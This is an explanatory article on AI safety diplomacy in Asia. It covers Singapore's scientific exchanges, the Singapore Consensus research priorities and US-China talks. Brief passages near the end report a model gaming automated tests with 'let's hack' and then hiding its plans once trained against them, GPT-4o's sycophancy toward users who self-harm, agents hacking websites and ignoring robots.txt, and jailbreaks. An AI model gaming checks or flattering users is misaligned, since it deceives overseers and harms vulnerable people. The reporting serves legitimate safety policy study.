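# Singapore and other Asian venues for international AI safety dialogue

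## What kinds of AI safety meetings are held in Asia?

International AI safety meetings bring together governments, researchers and companies from different countries to work out how to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing serious harm. Governments held their first such summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Since then, a growing share of the meetings has taken place in Asia, including in Seoul, New Delhi, Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, and above all in Singapore, where researchers and officials from the United States, China, the UK and other countries have met twice. The events range from a summit where heads of government sign a declaration to a closed meeting where two dozen scientists debate and then publish a short statement.

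### Why the safety of AI models is an international matter

Most of the worry is about frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. (Chinese texts more often refer to "large models", a wider class.) Few countries can build them. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). These figures are only a rough guide to who can build frontier models, because they measure hardware and companies can rent machines abroad.

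People use AI models nearly everywhere, so the models can cause harm in countries that had no part in building them. In 2026 the American company OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

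A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the developer cannot fix or recall copies that others have downloaded. Microsoft offers R1 to customers on its cloud service, while the US government ordered its civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, as the Chinese state-run paper Global Times reported in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). The order does not affect copies that other people already hold.

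*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and says that cooperation is the best way to address them. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) argues in *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) that safety research has to keep up with commercially driven research on capabilities, and that countries with limited resources will get further by pooling them.

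Neither argument shows that meetings help. National governments hold much of the power over frontier models. An American executive order of June 2026, for instance, sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the US government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, but it provides no such access for Singapore or Australia. And if two countries hold nine-tenths of the computing power, an agreement between them would achieve most of what a wider one could, so a sceptic may fairly ask why other countries should take part. Part of the answer is that the models affect those countries too, and some of them have learned to test them.

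### Terms for talks and for tests

Diplomats classify talks by the standing of the participants. In official dialogue, or Track 1, governments talk to governments. For example, during Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua announced in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai trace the idea to a meeting between the US and Chinese presidents in San Francisco in November 2023.

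Officials also take part in semi-official dialogue, or Track 1.5, but in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas without committing anyone to them. The Forum for Cooperation on AI, a series of dialogues with ties to research institutes in Washington and Brussels, roughly fits this description. Its July 2026 session followed the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but may not identify who said it. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, takes place among non-officials. For example, scientists from China and the West met at Ditchley Park, an English country house, in October 2023.

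An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and develops testing methods. The UK launched the first in 2023, and ministers told Parliament that it would give the state its own capacity for safety testing. Some countries use another name. For example, the American body is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

These institutes mostly do evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, an institute might give a model a hundred pieces of software with known security flaws and count how many of the flaws it finds. Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. A tester might present a request for malicious code as a scene in a novel to see whether the model writes the code.

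A standard is a document, adopted by a recognised standards body, that specifies how to do or measure something. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Guidance and research agendas are not standards, even if many countries approve of them.

### Four kinds of meeting

It makes sense to sort AI safety meetings by who speaks, whom they speak for and what the meeting produces, because the announced topic is nearly always the same. Priorities also differ depending on who is speaking. Six months of consultation before the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, or help for countries short of skills and infrastructure, while most other groups put safety first.

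At a government summit, ministers or heads of government speak for their states and produce a text that all of them can accept. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, the UK, Australia and Singapore. Its wording is flexible, using "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times and recognising that the signatories' approaches may differ with "national circumstances". Smaller groups can agree on more specific plans. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, ten countries and the European Union, without China, agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes and to align their work on research, standards and testing, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes*.

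Bilateral summits also belong here. They carry the highest authority but produce some of the least detailed texts. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a dialogue that, by the White House's account, would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. An investor quoted by The Straits Times listed a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion and a market crash as possible incidents, and asked who would be at each end of the line. Presidents do not usually settle such details themselves, so people with technical knowledge have to do it in a different kind of meeting.

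A scientific exchange is a large working conference at which participants speak as experts, including those employed by governments or companies. The main example is the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE) in Singapore. The first ISE drew over 100 people from academia, industry and government, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*, and produced the Singapore Consensus, a report on research priorities. Such a report is not binding, but it shows funders and laboratories which problems a broad group of specialists considers worth funding. It is also fairly easy to agree to because it calls for research rather than restraint, and a participant from a rival country concedes nothing by saying that a problem deserves study.

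Senior scientists also hold closed dialogues, which are smaller than the other meetings and make more demanding recommendations. The main series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), began at Ditchley Park. Its second meeting was held in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 and co-hosted by a Chinese research institute, the Beijing Academy of AI. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed the meeting's statement, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award. The statement names five red lines, or limits that AI development should never cross. On the second day, the scientists presented these to senior Chinese officials and company heads. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account from the organisers' side, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this did not commit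 them to anything.

The status of these dialogues can be easy to misread, as the Beijing meeting shows. The meeting was "unofficial" only in a loose sense, since UK government officials signed its statement, as did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The signatories issued the statement on 11 March 2024, and no legislature or ministry made it law, although AGORA's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists it as "enacted" that day.

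In a technical working group, the speakers are the people who run the tests or draft the documents, and they speak for an agency within a narrow brief. The network agreed on in Seoul works this way in its joint testing exercises, some of them led by Singapore, in which several institutes run the same evaluation on the same models with an agreed method. Older international bodies have their own groups. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held a workshop on AI testing in July 2026 that built on the benchmarking work of one of its study groups. Working groups produce test results, descriptions of methods and occasionally drafts that may become standards. Their work is both official and precise, which summit work rarely is, but its scope is limited. A working group can decide how to score a model's answers but not whether the developer releases the model.

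A single event can include several kinds of meeting. Officials announced more than 1,400 guests, over 140 forums and more than 300 product launches for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. At the conference, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier.

### From Bletchley Park to Shenzhen

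| Date | Place | Host | Kind of meeting | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | UK government | Government summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Closed scientists' dialogue | Five red lines |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea and the UK | Government summit | Seoul Declaration; plan for a network of institutes |
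| From November 2024 | No fixed place (launch in San Francisco) | The network of institutes | Technical working group | Joint tests of AI models |
| 26 April 2025 | Singapore | Singapore government | Scientific exchange | Singapore Consensus, 2025 edition |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | IDAIS | Closed scientists' dialogue | Statement on AI systems that escape human intentions |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | Indian government | Government summit | Summit declaration |
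| 14 May 2026 | Beijing | Chinese government | Government summit (two countries) | Agreement to hold official AI talks |
| 17–19 May 2026 | Singapore | Singapore government | Scientific exchange | Singapore Consensus, 2026 edition |
| 17–20 July 2026 | Shanghai | Chinese government | Government summit with trade fair | 29 signatures for a new AI organisation |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen | Chinese government | Government summit (two countries) | Promise of "joint guardrails", no details |

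IMDA dates the first exchange to May 2025, but the Singapore AI Safety Institute dates it to 26 April. IMDA may have used the date of the Singapore Consensus, which came out in May. The AI Seoul Summit has two dates because leaders agreed to their declaration on 21 May 2024 and ministers agreed to a separate statement on 22 May, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

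The last row is the hardest to fill in because accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, claiming that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account does not mention military use. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" at a press briefing without saying what they would be or when negotiations would start. Both sides refer to human control, but neither has published a definition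 of it.

Trump and Xi talked in Beijing on 14 May 2026. The second exchange opened in Singapore three days later, and on the day it closed, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI. Neither host's account connects the exchange to this diplomacy. The timing may well be chance, but it could lead people to give the venue too much credit.

More generally, the effect of a meeting's place is hard to separate from the effect of its kind. Singapore's two big meetings were both scientific exchanges, while the presidents' meetings in Asia were both in China. If rivals find it easier to agree in Singapore, the reason could be the city or the task, which was to agree on a research agenda. A cleaner comparison would hold the kind of meeting fixed and vary the place. IDAIS comes closest, since its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to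 mitigate extreme risks* lists dialogues in Oxford, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing the scientists could present their red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, which would presumably have been harder to arrange in England. So the place probably affected who heard the result, even if the scientists would have written much the same statement elsewhere. Nobody can rerun the Singapore exchange in another city with the same guests, and evidence of the city's effect has to come from who came, what they signed and what they did afterwards.

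## Why does Singapore host, and why do others come?

Singapore's government hosts AI safety meetings mainly because the country depends on AI models that it does not build. It wants some say in how foreign developers make them, and it hopes that a reputation for using AI safely will attract companies and researchers. The guests' reasons are harder to establish, since few have published any. The best-supported reasons are that the Singaporean government already works with both the American and the Chinese governments, that its minister takes part in person, and that the first exchange took place while thousands of AI researchers were in the city anyway.

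### What the government hopes to gain

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, opened both exchanges, and her speeches explain the government's aims. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (2025), she conceded that Singapore may not design the most advanced chips or originate the most sophisticated models. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she said the country "will not, and cannot, try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI" and would compete on trust instead. She argued that a company choosing a site for a research centre should consider how well the local AI systems are governed, as well as talent and infrastructure. She presented safety as a reason to choose Singapore, calling it "a vital aspect of our value proposition".

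In the same speech, Teo also raised a less commercial issue, over-dependence. She named it as one of her four main concerns about AI, along with lost trust, cyberattacks and jobs. When a foreign company's system fails, officials may not know how it works or how anyone decided who could use it. Teo (2026), in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, dismissed building everything at home as unachievable and said it gives "a false sense of security". If she is right, Singapore will keep using foreign frontier models, so its officials have good reason to get to know the people who make them.

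Teo likes to explain this with Changi Airport. Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, she said, yet it could not run an air hub without caring how manufacturers build aircraft, how engineers maintain them and how controllers manage the traffic. The analogy explains Singapore's motive well but is weaker on the means, because an aviation authority can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land, whereas a scientific exchange cannot keep an unsafe model out of the country. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference* (2023), Teo had already described AI as a technology that no country can stop at its borders.

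Her 2023 speech also has a better analogy for the hosting itself, in Singapore's water policy. Singapore used to import up to 80% of its water. In the 1990s it sent people to the United States to learn about membrane technology, and recycled water now covers up to 40% of its needs. It also holds a yearly water conference for international experts and awards a prize in the field. Hosting AI safety researchers looks like the same policy of learning a technology from abroad, becoming good at applying it and then inviting the world's specialists to visit.

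Singapore also has a regional motive for hosting. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials for a website of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, argues that safety research should take Southeast Asia's needs into account. Singapore chairs the AI governance working group of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, and that group is also the contact point for partners such as the United States, Japan and India. Singapore is more useful to its guests because it can also help win support in the region.

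However, the region's priorities differ somewhat from those of the exchange. Teo said in February 2026 that almost every policymaker she meets is upset about harmful AI-generated images, and that a discussion that feels too theoretical risks losing her ASEAN colleagues' attention. Research on how humans might lose control of AI systems, one of the exchange's main subjects, might feel theoretical to a minister whose voters are complaining about fake nude pictures. Regional leadership therefore explains Singapore's work on testing models in Asian languages better than it explains the exchange.

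A minister gave all of these reasons to audiences she wanted to impress. They are still believable, partly because they are self-interested and partly because they fit how Singapore behaves elsewhere. At the United Nations, for example, it chairs the Digital Forum of Small States, which launched an AI "playbook" for small states in 2024, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Small states tend to favour international rules and forums because they can rarely get their way alone.

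### How Singapore built its capacity

IMDA launched the Digital Trust Centre, which now serves as Singapore's AI safety institute, at an industry event on 1 June 2022, according to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*. The centre was placed at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) and was meant to develop ways to share data without exposing private information, work on checking whether AI systems are trustworthy, and train 100 specialists. Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* puts its funding at S$50 million (Singapore dollars) over five years from October 2022. ChatGPT came out the month after that funding began, so worries about today's frontier models cannot have been the original reason for the centre.

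The next step was the first Singapore Conference on AI, held from 4 to 6 December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit. Forty-two delegates attended, from 16 countries by Teo's count. Their task was to write down the questions about AI that most needed answers. They produced twelve, which the organisers listed in MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023). (MDDI is Teo's ministry, which had a different name at the time.) For each question, the delegates explained why it mattered and suggested how to measure progress on it.

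One question was about catastrophic risks and another about methods for safety evaluation, but others dealt with education, disinformation and the use of AI in science, so this was not yet a safety conference. Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) carries a notice that the questions do not necessarily represent the views of individual participants. Teo called the conference "an experiment".

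The method and some of the contacts carried over to the later exchanges. Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), an account by the conference's partner organisation, describes the joint writing of the questions as the core of the event. Guests at the 2025 exchange, which the government billed as the second edition of the same conference, also wrote a document together. The 2023 contributors included Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise working on AI safety, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *Brian TSE* (2023). Four participants also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI and flew on to New York for its first in-person meeting. Teo said in 2025 that the twelve questions had informed that body's discussions. This is plausible given the shared members, but she did not cite any passage in its work that came from the questions.

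On 22 May 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre as Singapore's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). A day earlier, leaders at the Seoul summit had agreed to launch a network of such institutes. The timing suggests that Singapore wanted an institute to bring to the network, and that designating an existing university centre was the quickest way to get one. IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign partners while the centre leads the technical work, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. Later in 2024 Singapore and the UK signed an agreement that covers safety research, testing frameworks and exchanges between their institutes, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*.

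Singapore's spending on AI safety is easy to overestimate. The S$50 million that is sometimes the only figure given for the institute also pays for research on privacy and work with local companies, and the government granted it well before the designation. The larger sums are for AI research in general. The state put over S$500 million into public AI research from 2019 to 2023, according to JTC's *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*, and it has committed over S$1 billion more for 2025 to 2030. The second programme covers fundamental research, applied research and training. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) names "responsible AI" as one of four priorities for the fundamental research.

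The share of the S$1 billion that will go to safety is not public. When He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how the government would divide the money among the three parts, MDDI (2026) replied that it generally does not disclose precise allocations. The S$1 billion is good evidence that Singapore wants to be a centre of AI research, but only weak evidence that safety is a large part of the plan, since a government keen on AI research with no interest in safety might have spent the same amount.

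### What the guests get out of it

The first exchange came at a convenient time. The United States and the UK had refused to sign the joint declaration at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, and the next summit, in India, was a year away. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped plan the exchange, told Euronews that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" and that Singapore's government was "clever" to show otherwise (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing and another member of the planning committee, called the resulting report a sign of shared commitment at a time of geopolitical division.

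Both men had helped to organise the event, so they had reason to speak well of it, but Tegmark's explanation is specific enough to be useful. Researchers who cared about safety had just watched governments fail to agree on a text, and they wanted to show that scientists could. They therefore wanted to meet soon, wherever they could, and Singapore offered to host.

OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all sent people. Tegmark's view is that they want to share their safety concerns and can do so without giving away their "secret sauce". This seems right, since a company learns what its rivals are worried about without committing itself to anything. But it would be equally true of a meeting in Paris or San Francisco, so it doesn't explain why they came to Singapore.

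Convenience probably mattered as well. The first exchange took place during the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference that brought some 8,500 participants to Singapore. It was the conference's first time in Asia, as far as Teo knew. Researchers who had already flown in from California or Beijing could attend the exchange by staying one more day. The government held the second exchange in May 2026, although another large AI conference, AAAI, had come to Singapore that January. So ICLR probably made it easier to start the series, but the organisers could evidently hold an exchange without a conference of that size taking place at the same time.

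The most common explanation for Singapore's appeal is that it is neutral. Chia (2024) reported in *S'pore aims to be trusted, neutral hub in global AI development* that in October 2024 the government was presenting the country as a "trusted and neutral" place for AI development amid competition between the United States and China. Damazo-Santos (2025) similarly wrote in *In Singapore, AI safety was never off the table* that the city-state had "positioned itself" as a neutral hub. These accounts describe how Singapore presents itself, but they do not show whether its guests were persuaded.

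Singapore's work with each side provides better evidence. According to Teo, her government worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance, and AI safety was one of the main subjects of a digital policy dialogue with China in 2024. Officials in both governments therefore had Singaporean counterparts who knew the subject before any invitation arrived. This familiarity may encourage attendance more than neutrality by itself, because officials who have to justify a trip can point to existing work.

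Guests also get quick access to governments, which few academic workshops can offer. On 28 May 2025, a month after the first exchange, Teo chaired a closed-door meeting in Singapore where ministers and senior officials from 18 countries and international organisations discussed how to advance the science of AI safety, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable* (2025). She had told the scientists in April that she hoped their work would serve as a bridge to that meeting.

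Some organisations also open offices in Singapore. FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does research on AI safety, opened its first office abroad there in 2026. It had already run events with IMDA and worked with Singapore's cybersecurity agency on the security of AI agents, according to FutureCIO's *FAR.AI opens first international office in Singapore* (2026). An executive praised the country's "institutional depth". Singapore's Economic Development Board, whose job is to attract investment, carries FAR.AI's announcement, *FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*, on its website. For Singapore, the office is the kind of result its "value proposition" is meant to produce. RVO (2026), a Dutch government agency that supports businesses, also describes Singapore as offering opportunities for collaboration with European partners.

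Chinese organisations also use the city. Concordia AI published a report on the state of AI safety in Singapore in July 2025 and presented it at an event there, with an IMDA official and Concordia's founder on the panel. According to the announcement, *AI Governance in Singapore*, the report shows how smaller states with limited resources can help shape norms for AI safety. Concordia is based in Beijing and has an obvious interest in a place where it can discuss its work with foreign officials and researchers.

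English must make all of this easier, since it is the language of Singapore's government and of most international AI research, and participants can draft a text together without translators. Visa rules could matter even more for a meeting that needs both Chinese and American scientists. In speeches at the exchanges, Teo cites neither language nor visa rules as a reason to come.

### Could another city do the same?

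Chinese and Western scientists can meet without Singapore, as they have in England, Italy and China through the IDAIS series. Some have taken part repeatedly. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as a signatory of three of the statements. The same page also names Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's own institute. If Singapore has an advantage, it must be in running larger and more official meetings than these closed dialogues.

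Britain has also hosted international AI safety talks, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration there in 2023 even though Britain is an American military ally. Britain also has the oldest AI safety institute and shares Singapore's advantage of working in English. But in the spring of 2025, Britain and the United States had just refused to sign the Paris summit's statement, so Singapore was a more natural place to repair the impression of disagreement that Paris had left. That advantage was temporary and could disappear if the British government's attitude changed.

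Seoul is a closer match. South Korea is also in Asia, has a safety institute that does joint tests with Singapore's, and hosted the 2024 summit, though China did not join the resulting plan for a network. South Korea is an American ally, but so is Britain, and China's attendance at Bletchley suggests that such an alliance need not be decisive. It may be more useful to compare what the hosts asked of their guests, since Seoul asked governments to join a network while Singapore only asked experts to write a document.

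Geneva might be the strongest competitor. Switzerland is more formally neutral than Singapore and has hosted talks between rivals for generations. Teo spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue there in July 2026, as GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era* reports. The next summit in the series that began at Bletchley is also due in Switzerland, according to a speaker in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). But a UN dialogue has to be open to every government, whereas Singapore could pick about a hundred people who knew the subject and ask them for a text within days. Switzerland could hold such a meeting outside the UN if its government wanted to.

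Abu Dhabi is harder to classify. Like Singapore, it is outside the United States' treaty alliances. Its state-funded Falcon language models might make it look like a competitor to the laboratories it would invite, but this can't be a strong objection, since Singapore also funds language models, though mainly for Southeast Asian languages.

These comparisons show no advantage unique to Singapore. Its strongest claim is that it combined several ordinary advantages and volunteered at the right time. Eileen Donahoe, a former American diplomat who moderated the panel that Digital Watch recorded, argued that "leading from the middle" may prove more powerful than people expect. Singapore is a reasonable example, but it also shows how much such leadership depends on one government's continued interest. On 24 January 2026, barely four months before the second exchange, Teo (2026) said in *Opening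 Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week* that her ministry was still "assessing the need" for one. By 20 February she was telling an audience that it would go ahead.

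## What does the Singapore Consensus say, and how was it agreed?

The Singapore Consensus lists the technical problems in AI safety that most need research. It first appeared in May 2025, and a second edition followed in July 2026. Both times, a committee of senior researchers circulated a draft, around a hundred experts commented on it in writing and at a meeting in Singapore, and a small team of writers revised it. The contributors broadly agreed that the problems are worth working on, but they did not all agree on which should come first. They left most policy questions aside.

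The Singapore Consensus covers what scientists still need to work out about AI risks. It complements the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the existing evidence on those risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs that review, and about thirty governments back it.

### Making the 2025 edition

A planning committee of eight academics, including Bengio, Tegmark, Xue and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, first prepared a consultation draft. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and about a dozen existing surveys and research agendas, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's safety institute. Most of the topics were therefore probably written down before the Singapore meeting began.

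The committee sent the draft to all the participants for comment. The participants, who came from 11 countries, then met for one day, 26 April 2025. If a hundred people split eight hours equally, each gets less than five minutes, so much of the detailed work must have happened in small groups or in writing. Five people coordinated the drafting: Tegmark, the researchers Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, and two IMDA officials. The text went through several rounds of revision, but the published account omits what the participants argued about and what the writers took out.

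In her opening remarks, Teo said the task was to "co-create a roadmap for global AI safety research". She also said that important research often fails to reach the policy discussions that need it. The organisers moved quickly to avoid that. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says the report came out on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, and calls it a "living document" that remains open to comments.

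On 28 May technical experts presented the report's three research areas to the ministers and senior officials at Teo's closed-door roundtable. MDDI's summary records that the participants acknowledged the report as "an important document to drive future global conversations", which is well short of adopting it. Teo issued the summary as chair, so it is the host's account of a private discussion. It records no commitment by any government to work on a particular problem. The participants stressed the need for joint research by industry and academia, with government funding and incentives for safety-focused development. They also discussed education, digital literacy and help for small states, which the report hardly covers because it is about technical research.

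### What "consensus" means here

"Consensus" here means something weaker than unanimity. The writers wanted to bring together points of "broad consensus among diverse researchers", and Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* aims to show "substantial consensus" on which research areas are important. Both editions list the contributors by name, but neither describes a vote or a signing. The 2025 edition adds that contributors speak as individuals and not necessarily for their organisations. An OpenAI researcher's name on the list would therefore show that the researcher took part, but not that OpenAI endorses the report or that the researcher agrees with all of it.

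The 2025 edition's discussion of loss of control shows how people can agree on a research agenda while disagreeing about the risk behind it. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. The Singapore Consensus quotes the International AI Safety Report on experts' disagreement about whether this could happen within the next several years. Some consider it implausible, some likely, and others fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The Consensus gives this disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk. Scientists who think loss of control is far-fetched and those who think it is imminent can both support that research, since each expects it to support their own view.

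The writers avoided arguments about definitions in a similar way. Researchers define terms such as "artificial general intelligence" differently, so the 2025 edition includes a glossary of how the report uses them and doesn't claim that its definitions are better than others.

This kind of agreement can guide research funding. It is much less useful for deciding whether to restrict a model, because that decision depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, and the contributors disagree on that.

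### Making the 2026 edition

IMDA attributed the update to a year of improving capabilities, the expected spread of AI agents and a growing number of incidents, including AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks. Teo had said in February that she hoped the second exchange would revise the priorities, and that she expected participants to discuss systems of several interacting agents.

The process was much the same as before, but with a larger committee. All eight members of the 2025 planning committee returned, and six people joined them, including Andrew Yao, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and an IMDA official. Casper and Mindermann were again among the lead writers, this time with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. The committee and all participants received the draft, and the writers revised it several times after written and in-person comments. More than 100 people from 13 countries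 attended the exchange. IMDA dates it to 17–19 May 2026, while the report gives only 18 and 19 May, probably because the main conference began on the second day.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out in July, so the writers had over a month after the meeting instead of twelve days. They still missed a few errors, including a 2025 paper repeatedly dated to 2005.

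The conclusion of the 2026 edition is more open about disagreement than the 2025 text. The writers report a "high level of agreement" on priorities but say that not all contributors agree on how to rank the research goals. Both can be true if contributors agree on which goals belong on the list but not on their order. The writers also acknowledge that they drafted the report in English, with contributors from only some parts of the world, and that billions of people who do not use AI have no part in the conversation.

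That same month, Teo told the governments gathered in Geneva that Singapore had hosted the exchange because much about AI risks is still unknown (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*).

### The research problems

The 2025 edition has three parts: risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, and control after deployment. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth. This structure is based on defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection, so that a later one may catch what an earlier one misses. For example, a developer might fail to discover in testing that a model can help with fraud, but a bank prepared for AI-enabled scams could still stop a fraudulent payment.

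Risk assessment estimates how likely an AI system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. Testing can show that a model is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe, because the model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find. The 2026 edition gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. In April 2025 the company's evaluations did not detect how excessively the model agreed with its users, and it affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In a large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI models already in use, so a small team testing one model before its release is bound to miss some.

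Laboratory test results are also a poor guide to how AI performs in ordinary use. An AI agent may do well on a benchmark, a standardised set of tasks, and still be unreliable at similar work in an office. Researchers then have to find out whether the benchmark measured the ability they cared about or only skill at that benchmark. Developers may also tune their models to a benchmark they know, so testers need to keep writing new ones.

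Another problem is how to let outsiders test a model thoroughly without exposing the developer's trade secrets. The Singapore Consensus says that, ideally, the auditor could not see the model's parameters and the developer could not see which tests the auditor runs. It describes this as technically possible, but somebody has to build the systems for it, and researchers still have to work out how much access each kind of test requires.

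The section on development follows the usual engineering order of deciding what a system should do, building it and checking that it does so. Even the first step is hard, because a model may follow the letter of an instruction but defeat its purpose. One model, whose programming work was scored by automatic tests, wrote "let's hack" and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. The 2025 edition adds that when the developer trained the model not to plan such hacks, it learned to hide its plans. Instructions are even harder to write when they have to suit many people, because people disagree about how AI should behave. The Singapore Consensus calls this disagreement "fundamentally unsolvable" and suggests borrowing procedures that people already accept for settling disputes, such as voting.

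It is also hard to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without making it less useful. Researchers use "unlearning" to mean suppressing a model's abilities in a chosen area. But a model that knows less about biohazards may also be less helpful to a medical student, and further training can bring back what the developer tried to remove.

The last step, checking the finished system, is far less advanced in AI than in other industries. Jet engine manufacturers can quantify the risk of certain failures, and some AI researchers hope to do the same by proving mathematically that a system has particular safety properties. The Singapore Consensus says that such methods cannot yet give strong assurances about how frontier models behave.

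The part on control covers ways of monitoring AI systems after their release and intervening when they do not behave as intended.

Societal resilience is about what happens outside the AI companies when prevention fails. The 2025 edition covered it in one paragraph at the end of the part on control. The 2026 edition has a separate part on it because the growing number of incidents had convinced the writers that prevention was not enough. One task is to set up shared reporting of serious incidents, much as rival aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. It is hard to prepare for incidents that nobody has seen yet, and even good response plans do not help unless organisations put them into practice.

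Another task is to show where an image or video came from. Developers can embed a hidden watermark in what their models generate, but someone who wants to deceive people can often remove it. The Singapore Consensus says watermarks are still useful and compares them to fingerprints, which a careful criminal can also avoid leaving. It says the biggest obstacle is that too few products use shared methods for marking AI content.

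Researchers also want better ways to identify the AI agents that now browse, write programs and trade online. Websites have long used a file named robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but some popular agents ignore it. An identity system for agents would have a similar weakness if agents could decline to use it.

### What changed between the editions

The 2026 edition pays more attention to harm that has already happened. On misuse, the 2025 edition mostly discussed what attackers might do and how researchers could test for it. One of its examples was a model that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the model's release. The 2026 edition could cite actual attacks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that someone had used its Claude models for a largely automated series of cyberattacks. The 2026 edition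 also says that new models abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Software owners can repair a flaw once somebody has found it, but this helps only if they act faster than attackers. The edition therefore calls for research on delivering repairs quickly, including to critical infrastructure.

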